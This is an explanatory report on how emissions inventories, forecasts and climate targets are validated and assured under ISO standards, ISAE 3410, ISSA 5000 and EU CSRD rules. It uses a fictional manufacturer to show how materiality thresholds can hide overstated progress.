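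The standard includes a sample opinion on a forecast of the emissions from transporting, using and disposing of a company's products. The forecast assumes, among other things, that customers use up the products within a year and that 80% of them are then recycled. The validator concludes that nothing suggests the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, and adds that actual results will probably differ from the forecast, perhaps materially.

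The standard isn't quite consistent about how much confidence the validation of a forecast should give. It defines levels of assurance as applying to historical information, but in another sample opinion, the validator sets out to obtain "limited assurance" that a forecast's assumptions are reasonable. A reader shouldn't assume that the phrase means the same thing for a forecast as it would for last year's emissions.

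The validation chapter also suits projects that claim emission reductions better than it suits corporate forecasts. Several of its requirements concern reductions against a hypothetical baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without a project. For example, a validator has to check whether the project and its baseline deliver the same function, and whether the project shifts emissions elsewhere. Corporate forecasts fall within the standard's scope, but much of the chapter is irrelevant to them.

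### How a programme could add a test of adequacy

ISO 14064-3 has no accounting rules of its own, so the checker and the client take their criteria from other sources, such as ISO 14064-1 (ISO's standard for company inventories), the GHG Protocol or the rules of a reporting programme. The checker must consider whether the criteria are suitable, including how they deal with boundaries, gases, calculation methods and disclosure. The criteria may include a minimum emissions cut, but they don't have to.

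The validation chapter has a natural place for a test that goes beyond whether the figures are right. A validator must determine whether the activity behind a forecast meets any eligibility criteria that the intended users have set. The standard mentions additionality as a possible criterion, and this is already such a test because it requires that a project's reductions would not have happened anyway.

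A climate programme could add its own eligibility rule, for instance that forecast emissions in 2030 must be at least 42% below those in 2020. The rival's forecast would then fail, even with sound assumptions and the same validator. The validator would be testing whether the forecast was adequate, but against a threshold set by the people who wrote the programme. SBTi Services is in much the same position when it applies the SBTi's criteria.

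A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "validated under ISO 14064-3" whether anyone tested adequacy. The opinion must identify the criteria, and the reader has to look them up to find out.

### Who may do the checking

Two other standards cover the organizations that do the checking. ISO/IEC 17029 sets general rules for their competence, consistency and impartiality in any sector. ISO 14065 sets rules for bodies that check environmental information, including how they handle complaints and appeals. ISO 14066 covers the skills of the individual teams.

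Under ISO/IEC 17029, a checker always assesses a claim made by the client, as European Accreditation (2021), the network of Europe's national accreditation bodies, noted in answer to a question about the standard. The rival claims that it will emit 90,000 tonnes, but not that this is low enough for the climate, so a checker working only from its claim has no reason to raise that issue.

ISO/IEC 17029 is too general to use alone. A programme has to supply the specific rules and processes, according to *ISO/IEC 17029 Conformity Assessment*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB. ISO's *Sustainability information* (2024) reproduces a definition from ISO/IEC 17029 under which the programme's owner may be a government, a trade association or the checking body itself. A firm could therefore write the rules, check clients against them and charge for the work. This isn't necessarily improper,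 but readers have reason to find out who wrote the programme.

These standards also don't require the checker to be an outsider. Both ISO/IEC 17029, as ISO (2019) summarizes it, and ISO 14064-3 allow first-party checks, in which an organization checks its own claim, and second-party checks, in which the checker has an interest in the claim, as a customer might. The checker must still be impartial, but a company's internal team could follow ISO 14064-3 without any outside firm seeing the figures.

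To accredit a verification firm, a national body such as ANAB or France's Cofrac assesses whether the firm meets the standards for impartiality, competence and consistent work. Accreditation gives readers some protection against a firm that doesn't know how to count emissions or has an undisclosed interest in the result, but it doesn't establish that any particular client's figures are right.

Cofrac's *Validation et verification* promotes ISO/IEC 17029 as the perfect tool for checking that companies' objectives are "not only achievable but also achieved in practice". That is a fair, if slightly enthusiastic, summary of the two ISO checks.

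The results also go out of date. According to *Conformity assessment*, ISO's guidance on programmes, a validation or verification statement is normally a one-off judgement on the information available at the time, with no period of validity. Any later check is separate and doesn't extend the earlier statement. If the rival's new boilers arrive three years late, its validated forecast remains published, and nobody has to look at it again unless a programme requires it or someone orders another check.

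### The new ISO 14019 series

In February 2026, ISO published three of the four planned parts of ISO 14019, which extends this kind of checking to sustainability information in general. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains that the series complements ISO 14065 by adding social and governance matters to environmental ones. A checker could use the series to check a company's statements about workplace injuries or the composition of its board, whether in words or numbers.

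ISO's *Sustainability information* (2026) is Part 1 of a series and contains the general principles. Part 2 covers verification, and Part 4 covers the checking bodies. Part 1 also includes a table that matches ISO's terms to those in ISSA 5000, which should help readers who receive reports from both accountants and ISO verifiers. As in ISO 14064-3, the criteria come from a programme, so the series leaves any test of adequacy to the programme's owner.

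A draft of Part 2, ISO's *Sustainability information* (2024), required a verifier to ask slightly more than ISO 14064-3 does before accepting a job, though the final text may differ. The verifier had to question whether the company's information covered the relevant matters and used meaningful measures, partly to avoid supporting greenwashing. The verifier also had to decide whether the results would be useful and not misleading. Under these rules, a verifier might have turned away a manufacturer that wanted only the emissions from its office lights verified, but would probably have accepted the rival, which reports its total emissions.

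Part 3, on validation, is still in preparation. Albania's standards body, DPS, lists it in *Sustainability information* (2026) as a working draft whose comment period closed on April 4. BSI's proposal for this part cites growing public expectations that sustainability reports be "truthful, reasonable and plausible".

The planned scope is narrower than that suggests. In the version given in *Sustainability information*, from Germany's standards body, DIN, a note excludes confirming that a company will plausibly achieve a future outcome. The Albanian listing has no such note, so the wording may have changed during drafting and could change again. If the note stays, validation under the new standard will not include assessing likelihood, which is optional in ISO 14064-3. A validator could then validate a company's assumptions and methods without confirming that the company would plausibly reach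 its target, or that the target was worth reaching.

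## How accountants assure emissions under ISAE 3410 and ISSA 5000

A company can also hire an accounting firm, which can follow its profession's own standards instead of ISO 14064-3. ISAE 3410 has been the main one for emissions since 2013. It covers a GHG statement, which consists of the company's GHG inventory and notes on how the company compiled it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012) reproduces the original text.

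The IAASB (2025) announced in May that it had approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410, because the newer ISSA 5000 covers all sustainability information, including emissions. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so 2027 will be the first year under the new standard for companies that report by calendar year. Firms may adopt it earlier. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), ISSA 5000 also replaces ISAE 3000, the profession's general assurance standard, for sustainability work.

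A report on 2025 emissions can still follow ISAE 3410. Suppose the manufacturer, which emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, hires a firm to assure its 2025 statement. The manufacturer reports 79,000 tonnes, exactly on the straight line to its 2030 target, and announces a 21% cut. But the December gas invoices for its largest plant arrived late, and nobody entered them. The missing gas accounts for 3,000 tonnes, so the true total is 82,000 tonnes, an 18% cut.

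### Accepting the work

The firm has to be independent and competent. If it had helped calculate the emissions, it would be reviewing its own work, which ISAE 3410 lists as a threat to independence. The skills it needs depend on the client. To check an office that reports only its electricity, the firm may need little more than the bills and an official emission factor, but to check a smelter it needs engineers on the team.

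The firm then decides whether the statement would be useful to its readers. It should probably turn down a company with large furnaces that reports only the emissions from its electricity. It should also refuse to drop a source partway through the engagement if the company's real reason is to avoid an unfavorable conclusion.

The criteria must at least cover which operations count as the company's, which gases to include, how to calculate emissions (with any adjustments to the base year), and what to disclose. They don't have to require a minimum emissions cut, so the rival's statement is as acceptable as the manufacturer's.

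Some emissions are too uncertain to assure. One example in the standard is a company whose emissions come largely from unmonitored leaks. A statement that is too uncertain for reasonable assurance is also too uncertain for limited assurance.

An accounting firm may be right to leave scope 3 emissions out of an engagement if the data come from suppliers whose records it can't rely on. But if scope 3 emissions are much larger than scopes 1 and 2, as they can be for service companies, the firm may decide that a statement without them isn't worth assuring, because they can be the emissions that matter most to readers.

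### How large an error has to be

Practitioners often start from a percentage of total reported emissions when they set the threshold for a material error, but ISAE 3410 doesn't specify the percentage. If the firm chooses 5%, its threshold for the manufacturer is 3,950 tonnes. The missing 3,000 tonnes are 3.8% of the reported figure, so they fall below the threshold.

The firm also plans its tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, so that small errors are less likely to add up to a material one unnoticed. For example, two errors of 2,500 tonnes would each be below 3,950 tonnes, but together they would exceed it.

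The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, but a firm that gives limited assurance accepts a greater chance of missing an error above it.

### Looking for likely errors

The firm next studies the company to learn how its figures could be wrong. It looks at the company's climate goals because they can be a reason to misstate emissions. ISAE 3410 points out that a company that has promised to become carbon neutral may want to understate its emissions, while one that expects to join an emissions trading scheme may overstate them to get a larger allowance. Managers whose pay depends on a climate target also have a personal motive. By the same reasoning, a company that is about to set a target gains from overstating its base-year emissions. The firm can consider all of this without judging whether the manufacturer's 42% is enough.

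Most errors are probably mundane. The standard's examples include poorly controlled spreadsheets, unit conversion mistakes, and overlooked leaks. A late invoice is a similar source of error.

In reasonable assurance, the firm considers separately, for each material type of emission, whether the company recorded everything, used the right quantities, and put them in the right year. This makes the firm more likely to think about invoices that arrive in January for gas burned in December. In limited assurance, the firm can assess the risk for emissions from gas as a whole.

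The firm also decides which sites to visit. For reasonable assurance, it will often visit every site that is individually significant, which might mean any site with more than 15% of total production. For limited assurance, it usually visits fewer sites, but it may still need to visit some if the company has several large fuel-burning sites, because work at head office alone may not provide a meaningful level of assurance. If a visit isn't practical, the firm can study energy flow diagrams or satellite images.

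### Limited and reasonable assurance side by side

ISAE 3410 sets out the two levels in parallel columns. The main differences are these:

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the company's controls | Ask staff about the general control environment, the data system and the results of the company's own risk assessment | Also study specific controls, and check that their design is sound and that they exist |
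| Testing controls | No specific requirement | Required if the firm relies on the controls, or if other tests can't provide enough evidence |
| Testing the data | Depends on the risks, often with more weight on questions and comparisons | Detailed tests or comparisons for every material type of emission |
| Comparing figures with expectations | The expectation may be only that emissions should rise or fall | The expectation must be precise enough to reveal a material error |
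| Following up a surprising figure | Ask the company, then consider whether to do more | Ask the company and get evidence for its answer |
| Checking estimates | Check that the methods are appropriate and consistent | Also test the assumptions and data, test the controls, or make an independent estimate |
| Conclusion | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement departs from the criteria | The statement "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the criteria |

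The quotations come from the 2012 model reports. A revision of ISAE 3000 amended ISAE 3410 for reports dated on or after December 15, 2015, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022).

Limited and reasonable assurance can involve quite different amounts of work on the same item. If a plant measures its emissions with a sensor, a firm giving limited assurance might ask how often staff calibrate it. For reasonable assurance, the firm might check the calibration records or test the sensor.

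In the case of the manufacturer's missing gas, a firm giving limited assurance might compare total emissions with output. Emissions per unit would look about 3.7% lower than they were, which the firm might not find remarkable. If it did ask, it could well accept the explanation of a manager who sincerely believed that new burners had saved the gas. For reasonable assurance, the firm would need evidence of the saving. It would probably check the gas invoices and find only eleven months of them. It also has to consider asking outsiders for confirmation, and the gas supplier would know how much it delivered.

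Reasonable assurance could also miss the error, for example if the firm sampled invoices only from other plants, and limited assurance could find it if the firm visited that plant. Reasonable assurance is more likely to find the error, but a reader of the report has no way to work out how likely either is to do so.

The firm can also rely partly on the company's controls, meaning its routines for preventing errors. For example, the manufacturer might have each plant confirm on a monthly list that it has entered its gas invoices. Before relying on the list, the firm has to find out whether staff used it properly all year, and asking them isn't enough.

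The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces the standard's rules on testing controls. Finding no errors in the figures doesn't count as evidence that the controls work. The firm can reuse test results from an earlier year if nothing relevant has changed, but it must test the controls again at least once in every three engagements. In reasonable assurance, it must treat the possibility that managers override the controls as a serious fraud risk, however honest those managers seem.

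### What happens to an error the firm finds

If the firm finds the missing gas, it must tell the manufacturer and ask it to correct the statement, even though 3,000 tonnes is below the threshold. Only clearly trivial errors are exempt. Most companies would presumably agree to the correction, and the published total would be 82,000 tonnes.

But the manufacturer can refuse to correct the errors. The firm must then consider the manufacturer's reasons and decide whether the uncorrected errors are material, individually or together. If the firm keeps its materiality threshold at 3,950 tonnes and has found no other errors, it can issue a clean conclusion on the reported 79,000 tonnes. The manufacturer must give the firm a summary of the uncorrected errors and state in writing whether it believes they are immaterial. The assurance report doesn't have to include that summary, so readers may never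 learn about the missing emissions.

Every report under ISAE 3410 must state that emissions figures are inherently uncertain. A limited assurance report must add that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. It usually also describes the accounting firm's procedures in more detail, because readers need to know how much the firm did. The model limited assurance report, for instance, discloses that the firm didn't test the data behind the company's estimates. A reasonable assurance report describes the work only briefly, so readers who judge thoroughness by length will wrongly conclude that the limited assurance engagement was more thorough.

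At its March 2012 meeting, where it approved the standard, the IAASB was still discussing how limited assurance reports should describe the procedures, and the "trigger point" for extra work when a firm suspects a material error. In the final text, a firm giving limited assurance has to investigate once it believes the statement may be materially wrong, and continue until it can decide whether it is. A discrepancy of 3,000 tonnes might not trigger an investigation, because it is below the threshold.

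### What a 3,000-tonne error does to reported progress

For someone who wants to know how much the manufacturer emitted in 2025, an error of 3.8% is tolerable. For someone who wants to know how much it has cut, the same error is far more serious:

overstatement of progress = missing tonnes ÷ tonnes really cut = 3,000 ÷ 18,000 = one sixth

The materiality threshold is a percentage of the company's current emissions, not of the reduction it reports. When the reduction is small compared with current emissions, an error below the threshold can still be a large share of the reduction.

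The missing gas also puts the manufacturer almost nine months behind schedule, because its emissions are 82,000 tonnes rather than the 79,000 that would be exactly on schedule. To reach 58,000 tonnes in 2030, it has to cut 4,800 tonnes a year instead of 4,200.

The problem is worst in the early years of a target. Suppose the manufacturer reports emissions exactly on its straight line every year, and the firm uses a 5% threshold. If the reported figure is too low by the full 5%, the results are:

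| Year | Reported emissions | 5% of reported emissions | True emissions | Reported cut | True cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 95,800 tonnes | 4,790 tonnes | 100,590 tonnes | 4.2% | None (emissions rose 0.6%) |
| 2025 | 79,000 tonnes | 3,950 tonnes | 82,950 tonnes | 21% | 17.1% |
| 2030 | 58,000 tonnes | 2,900 tonnes | 60,900 tonnes | 42% | 39.1% |

In 2021, an error just under the threshold could hide that emissions hadn't fallen. By 2030, the error distorts the percentage much less, but the company has still missed its target.

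The base-year figure can also be wrong. If the manufacturer's true emissions were 95,000 tonnes in 2020 and 82,950 in 2025, both errors are at the edge of the threshold and the true cut is 12.7%. The company could have clean assurance reports for both years and still overstate its progress by about two thirds. This is close to the worst case, since honest errors can also go the other way or cancel out, but a company with a target has a reason to overstate its base-year emissions and understate its current ones.

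The firm could use a lower threshold. To keep the error in the reported cut within 5% of the cut, it would need a threshold of 1,050 tonnes in 2025, or 1.3% of reported emissions. That would be demanding but perhaps possible for a company that mostly burns metered fuel. In 2021 the threshold would have to be 210 tonnes, or 0.2%, and the company's meters and emission factors may not be that precise. A claim about progress in the first year or two of a target is therefore weak, however good the firm is.

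ISAE 3410's guidance lists comparisons with a base year among the matters that can affect the materiality threshold, and the company's progress toward its climate objectives among the qualitative factors. A careful practitioner could therefore decide that the 3,000 tonnes are material because they change the company's status from "on track" to "behind schedule". This seems the better judgement for a company that advertises its progress, but another practitioner could use the full 3,950 tonnes as the threshold and still comply with the standard.

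### Why the 21% falls outside ISAE 3410

The firm's conclusion covers the 79,000 tonnes, but probably not the 21% cut since 2020. ISAE 3410's scope excludes several kinds of information related to emissions, including product footprints, hypothetical baselines and "key performance indicators based on emissions data". The standard's example is a carmaker's average emissions per kilometre. A percentage cut fits the description too, since it is a ratio of two emissions figures. A company that wants assurance on the percentage can ask for it under ISAE 3000.

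If the GHG statement mentions a percentage reduction, the practitioner should consider whether the comparison is appropriate. It might not be if the company has sold a large plant, changed its emission factors or started measuring differently. Checking the comparison in this way would not reveal missing data, such as an omitted gas invoice.

The firm may not have examined the 2020 figure either. Its conclusion can cover the current year alone, as long as the statement and the report make that clear. The standard explains that an error in an earlier year doesn't normally affect the current year's emissions, because each year's total starts from zero. But the percentage depends equally on both years, so an error in the earlier figure does affect it. If the firm happens to learn of a material error in an earlier year's figure, it must raise it with the company and, if the company doesn't correct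 it, disclose the problem in its report.

The words "on track" often appear elsewhere in the same document, such as in the chief executive's letter. The firm has to read the rest of the document and discuss anything that could undermine the statement's credibility. It may ask the company to remove claims it can't substantiate, including speculative ones about future action. If the company refuses, the firm can withhold its report or, where the law allows, withdraw. Reading for inconsistencies provides much less than assurance, and it wouldn't catch a letter based on the wrong 79,000, because the letter would be consistent with the statement.

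In the standard's sample wording on carbon offsets, the firm similarly reports that it checked whether the company bought them and described them fairly, but gives no opinion on whether they reduced emissions.

### How ISSA 5000 treats progress and targets

ISSA 5000 applies to all sustainability information without that exclusion, so one engagement can cover the 79,000 tonnes, the 21% and the 2030 target. Assurance providers who aren't accountants can also use it, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000, General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*. They must follow rules on ethics and quality management at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

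The change could matter for progress claims. Under ISSA 5000, the firm determines materiality for the quantitative disclosures, including a published 21% cut. If the firm applies a 5% threshold to the cut, it can tolerate an error of about one percentage point. The manufacturer's error is three points, so the missing gas that was immaterial to the total would be material to the percentage.

This works only if the percentage is part of the engagement. Unless the law requires more, the manufacturer can ask for assurance on the 79,000 tonnes alone. The firm must then judge whether the narrower scope is appropriate and whether the engagement as a whole would be useful and not misleading. A firm could reasonably object to assuring the tonnage without the headline percentage, but the requirement is general and another firm might accept. A company can also get reasonable assurance for some figures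 and limited assurance for others, so readers have to check which level applies to the figure they care about.

*ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute ICPAK, classes targets and transition plans as forward-looking information. Suppose the manufacturer also publishes a forecast of 58,000 tonnes for 2030, based on its plan to install electric furnaces. For limited assurance, the firm must evaluate whether the manufacturer followed the criteria, whether its methods are appropriate and consistent, and whether any changes since last year make sense. The requirement doesn't specifically mention testing the forecast's assumptions, but the firm must consider whether to do more.

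For reasonable assurance, the firm must also do at least one of three things. It can test the company's method, assumptions and data, such as the furnace delivery dates. It can make its own estimate or range and compare the forecast with that. Or it can use evidence from events up to the date of its report, such as the signing of the furnace contract, though this can't establish what the company will emit in 2030.

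These procedures resemble ISO validation. The assurance firm has to understand the company's targets, and any link between them and managers' pay, because they affect the risk of misstatement. As in ISO validation, the firm doesn't compare the target with what the climate requires unless the criteria include such a test, so the rival's 10% target wouldn't be a problem.

The accountancy body ACCA describes an "expectation gap" between what users believe assurance delivers and what it is designed to do under the standards, and says the gap may be wider for forward-looking information. Antonis Diolas, ACCA's head of audit and assurance policy, told The Accountant that assurance on such information concerns its "preparation and disclosure". A reader who sees "independently assured" beside a 2030 target could easily conclude that an expert expects the company to meet it.

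Clear assurance reports would help, and the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) gives firms eight models, some with clean conclusions and some with modified ones. But a company can put the word "assured" on its website without including the report's explanation.

### Is limited assurance too weak?

There is a good case that limited assurance is too weak, at least for progress claims. The firm concludes only that it noticed nothing to suggest a material misstatement, and a firm that looks less hard will notice less. A company that mainly wants the word "assured" in its report has an incentive to buy the cheapest version. In the manufacturer's case, the cheaper procedures would probably miss the gas.

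The standards contain partial safeguards against companies using limited assurance to get by with bad data. Under ISSA 5000, limited assurance has to be meaningful, and the firm must gather stronger evidence where it sees higher risk and investigate any suspected material error. A client also can't move down from reasonable to limited assurance partway through without a good reason. Under ISAE 3410, a company with unreliable records may have to start with agreed-upon procedures or consulting work instead.

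This answer is fair, but it depends on each firm's judgement of what is "meaningful". Limited assurance may be nearly as informative as reasonable assurance for a company with one office and an electricity bill, but it leaves a lot of room for error when a company has a dozen factories and a target to defend. Most readers see the same short phrase in both cases.

The standards prescribe procedures but give no figures on how many errors those procedures catch, so how much either level of assurance improves published emissions data is an empirical question. Simply comparing error rates at companies with and without assurance would be misleading. If 10 out of 100 assured companies had material errors, compared with 30 out of 100 companies without assurance, assurance might have caused the difference. But companies with good records might also have been more willing to seek assurance, in which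 case their figures would have been better anyway.

Restatements, where a company corrects figures it has already published, are also hard to interpret. An assured company may restate more often because its assurance firm finds old mistakes, which would make effective assurance look harmful. Restatement counts also miss errors that companies fix before publication. Scope 3 coverage could shrink under assurance if companies leave out emissions that can't be checked.

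A better test would compare companies' errors before and after a law forced them to get assurance. To compare limited with reasonable assurance, a second firm could re-examine a random sample of statements that had passed limited assurance, this time at the reasonable level. The share with material errors would show how often the first firms had missed them.

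## Limited assurance and climate promises in European law

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to publish a sustainability statement in their management report and to have an outside party assure it, starting with reports covering 2024. In 2026 the EU cut the number of companies the law covers, cancelled a planned move to reasonable assurance, and rewrote what companies must disclose about their climate targets.

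### Who still has to report

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The original law would eventually have covered any company that exceeded two of three thresholds: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover, and €25 million in total assets.

The thresholds measure a company's size and take no account of its emissions. If the fictional manufacturer had 900 employees and a turnover of €600 million, it would not have to report, although it emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020. A consultancy with 1,100 employees and the same turnover would. (From here on, suppose that the manufacturer and its rival both exceed the thresholds.)

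The timetable depends on when a company first came under the law, as Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) sets out:

| Company | What happens now |
|---|---|
| Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | They began with 2024. Those below the new thresholds leave from 2027, and member states may release them for 2025 and 2026 |
| Other large companies | Those above the new thresholds start with 2027 and publish in 2028 |
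| Small and medium-sized listed companies | Exempt |
| Non-EU companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover in each of two years, and an EU subsidiary or branch above €200 million | They start with 2028 and publish in 2029 |

The Commission has to review by April 30, 2031 whether to extend the law to more companies.

### What the assurer concludes on

The assurer, who may be the company's financial auditor, gives a conclusion on whether the statement complies with the directive and with the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the detailed rules on what to disclose. The conclusion also covers the process the company used to decide what to report, its disclosures under the EU's classification of sustainable activities, and the digital tags that make the report machine-readable. Companies don't have to add the tags until the Commission adopts rules for them.

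The process matters because a company reports on climate only if climate is material to it. Under the EU's "double materiality" principle, climate can be material because the company affects it or because climate change affects the company's finances. This is different from the assurer's materiality threshold, which applies to errors. A steelmaker that wrongly decided climate was immaterial could leave out its emissions and still publish a statement in which every figure was correct.

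CEAOB (2024), the committee of Europe's audit regulators, advises practitioners in its guidelines on limited assurance to check that the process meets the ESRS and that the company followed the process it describes. If they come to believe that the statement omits a material matter, their conclusion must reflect that. The CSRD is stricter on this point than voluntary assurance, in which the manufacturer could ask a firm to check only its figure of 79,000 tonnes for 2025.

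The conclusion takes the negative form usual for limited assurance. If there is a material misstatement, the practitioner issues a qualified conclusion, or an adverse one if the misstatement is pervasive. If the practitioner can't get enough evidence, they issue either a qualified conclusion or none.

The practitioner may also add an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which points readers to something the company has already disclosed, such as heavy reliance on estimates for scope 3. This paragraph doesn't mean the practitioner found an error, and under the guidelines it can't replace a qualified conclusion. Counting emphasis paragraphs as failures therefore overstates how many statements were wrong.

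### The missing EU standard

The Commission had until October 1, 2026 to adopt an EU standard for limited assurance. It also had to adopt one for reasonable assurance by October 1, 2028, if an assessment found that auditors and companies could manage it. The 2026 directive moves the first deadline to July 1, 2027 and removes the second standard. The mandatory level will stay at limited assurance unless the EU changes the law again.

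Until the Commission acts, practitioners follow any national rules and can use the non-binding CEAOB guidelines. In its original proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission said it would issue "targeted assurance guidelines by 2026". The corresponding recital in the final directive doesn't include that promise.

If the Commission takes until its deadline, the standard will arrive halfway through 2027, the first year for which companies must report thousands of tonnes of newly covered emissions. By then, companies will have designed their record-keeping without knowing exactly what their assurers must do. The standard would still arrive before assurers finish work on the 2027 reports in 2028.

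### What companies must disclose about their targets

The Commission adopted revised ESRS on July 3, 2026. According to Linklaters, the European Parliament and the Council did not object by the September 4 deadline. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* reports that the EU published the standards in its Official Journal on September 21. They become compulsory for financial years starting in 2027, but companies may use them a year early.

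EFRAG, the association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, had proposed cutting mandatory datapoints by 61%, but the rules on climate targets stayed mostly the same. EFRAG's *ESRS E1 Climate Change* (2026), which reproduces the revised climate standard, requires a company to disclose its emission reduction targets, the scopes they cover, and, if coverage differs from the emissions inventory, the share of each scope's emissions covered.

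Several of these rules would make a weak target easier to recognize:

- Targets must be gross. A company that plans to emit 70,000 tonnes and buy 12,000 tonnes of carbon credits can't present this as a target of 58,000.
- A company with only an intensity target must also give the total emissions it implies. If the rival promised 30% less per unit while expecting output to grow by 60%, it would have to disclose that its emissions would rise from 100,000 to 112,000 tonnes.
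- The base year must be recent and representative, though a company may keep the base year of an existing target. It can't change the baseline unless there is a key change in what the target or the report covers.

The company must also state whether its targets are "science-based and compatible with limiting global warming to 1,5 °C". It must name the framework, method and underlying scenarios it used, and briefly explain how it considered future changes in sales, regulation and technology. A company with an SBTi-validated target would presumably name the SBTi here.

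The rival can comply by stating that its 10% target is not compatible with 1.5°C. Nothing in the standard makes it choose another target.

A company that reports a transition plan (a plan for adapting its strategy and business model to a low-carbon economy) must also explain how any targets in the plan that aren't compatible with 1.5°C compare with reference values. For example, if the rival used the SBTi's former minimum as its reference, it would have to show its 90,000 tonnes for 2030 beside the reference value of 58,000. The Commission added this rule to EFRAG's draft. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice*, a comparison by the Belgian auditors' institute IBR-IRE, explains that companies can still report such targets but must be open about the gap and not imply that the targets align with the Paris Agreement.

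The rule is useful, but it applies only to companies with a transition plan. A company without one must still make the general statement about 1.5°C for any targets it has set, but otherwise it only has to say that it has no plan and indicate whether and when it expects to adopt one. A company that has done some planning may therefore end up explaining its shortfall in more detail than one that has done none.

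A company that has a plan must describe the main actions, the investment and funding they need, the assumptions behind them, and its progress, including the resources it has deployed and the emission cuts it has achieved or expects. The manufacturer would have to report on its electric furnaces as well as its total emissions, which would help readers judge whether it could plausibly reach 58,000 tonnes. It could leave out some details, such as trade secrets, if it disclosed that it had used the exemption.

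Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, would have gone further by requiring large companies to adopt a climate transition plan. The 2026 directive repealed that requirement before it applied, because lawmakers considered it disproportionate and a source of legal uncertainty. Companies now have to disclose a transition plan only if they have one.

### How an assurer deals with a weak target

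Suppose that everything else in each company's statement is correct. The results for its climate target should be roughly these:

| What the company publishes | Does the target meet the SBTi's 42% minimum? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's 42% target, described as compatible with 1.5°C under the SBTi's method | Yes | Clean |
| The rival's 10% target, described as incompatible, with the gap explained | No | Clean |
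| The rival's 10% target, described as compatible | No | Qualified or adverse, if the assurer catches it |
| No target and no transition plan, both disclosed | There is no target to judge | Clean |

The rival gets a clean conclusion if it admits that its target is too weak, but not if it claims that the target is strong enough. This is how a disclosure law should work. The admission is important to investors, but they have to read the statement to find it, because they can't learn anything about the target from the clean conclusion alone.

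In the third case, accuracy and adequacy overlap. Once a company claims that its target is compatible with 1.5°C, the claim is part of the reported information, and the assurer has to consider whether it is materially wrong. That requires a benchmark for adequacy, which the assurer takes from the framework the company has named.

That is easy with a 10% target, but much harder when a company with only scope 1 emissions promises to cut them by 21% from 2025 levels by 2030. The company can point to the SBTi's April 2026 method, under which 21% is enough, but critics doubt that targets set this way are still enough collectively to limit warming to 1.5°C. An assurer can check that the company applied the SBTi's method correctly, but cannot settle whether the SBTi chose the right method.

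The CEAOB guidelines support this reading. For forward-looking information, they tell practitioners to focus on whether the statement presents the company's actual targets and plans. Practitioners aren't expected to guarantee that the plans will succeed, but they should remain critical, including about whether the company has used appropriate methods and applied them consistently.

The guidelines do give practitioners some room to object to an implausible promise. If a forecast seems unreasonable, they must assess whether it still meets the ESRS requirements for the quality of information. One of these is neutrality, which requires a company that reports an aspiration to also report what could prevent it. Suppose the manufacturer forecasts 58,000 tonnes in 2030 but its board has refused to fund electric furnaces. If the statement omits that refusal, the practitioner has a good reason to qualify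 the conclusion.

The manufacturer can fix the problem by disclosing that it has no money for the furnaces. The statement is then neutral, though the target is no more likely to be met. Like ISO validation, the guidelines' test catches promises that are too optimistic but not ones that are too small, such as the rival's.

Reported progress gets more attention than it did under ISAE 3410, because the assured statement includes the company's explanation of its progress. The underlying figures may still be weak, especially for the base year.

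The manufacturer's 2020 figure is part of its target disclosure, so a careful practitioner would look at it. But the guidelines don't require work on comparative figures from earlier years in a company's first report. If the company includes such figures voluntarily, the assurance report should normally make clear that it doesn't cover them. Practitioners also don't have to test the company's controls, or the details of any disclosure or estimate, unless they think such tests would be effective.

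A company can also receive a clean conclusion despite large gaps in its scope 3 data. It can't require suppliers with 1,000 or fewer employees to provide more information than the EU's voluntary reporting standard specifies, and the assurer must respect those suppliers' right to refuse. The company may use estimates instead. In its first three years of reporting, if value-chain information isn't available, it can explain what it tried to obtain and why it failed.

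Companies are also harder to compare because they can now choose which emissions boundary to use. According to IBR-IRE, a company may count emissions by its share of ownership or by which plants it operates, rather than by the default method, which is based on financial control. If the manufacturer owned half of a plant that emitted 20,000 tonnes, and its partner operated the plant, the manufacturer would count 10,000 tonnes by ownership and none by operation. An assurance provider could give a clean conclusion on either figure. The company has to disclose its method, so readers can at least find out why two similar companies report different totals.

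### What the first reports can tell us

The assurance conclusions in the first CSRD reports are a poor measure of how accurate companies' emissions data are. Because time was short, the guidelines let practitioners skip the normal risk assessment procedures in the first year of an engagement and just identify the disclosures where material errors were likely. A clean conclusion from that year may therefore rest on less work than a later one.

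The reports also don't cover the whole EU. Some member states, such as Germany, Spain and the Netherlands (EY, 2026), had not written the CSRD into national law, so companies there had no legal duty to publish a statement. The companies that reported anyway were probably better prepared than those that didn't. A comparison of qualified conclusions between countries would have to allow for this, and for the different national rules that practitioners followed.

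The first reports showed that companies and assurers could concentrate on the wrong things. EY observes that most companies used the list of required disclosures as an index, which led to duplication and made reporting look like a compliance exercise. The 2026 directive records companies' concerns about the assurers' work and calls for clearer rules to reduce the risk that assurers "inadvertently encourage" unnecessary reporting. This is a plausible result of a new law without a common assurance standard, because assurers who aren't sure what the law requires have good reason to ask for more documents.

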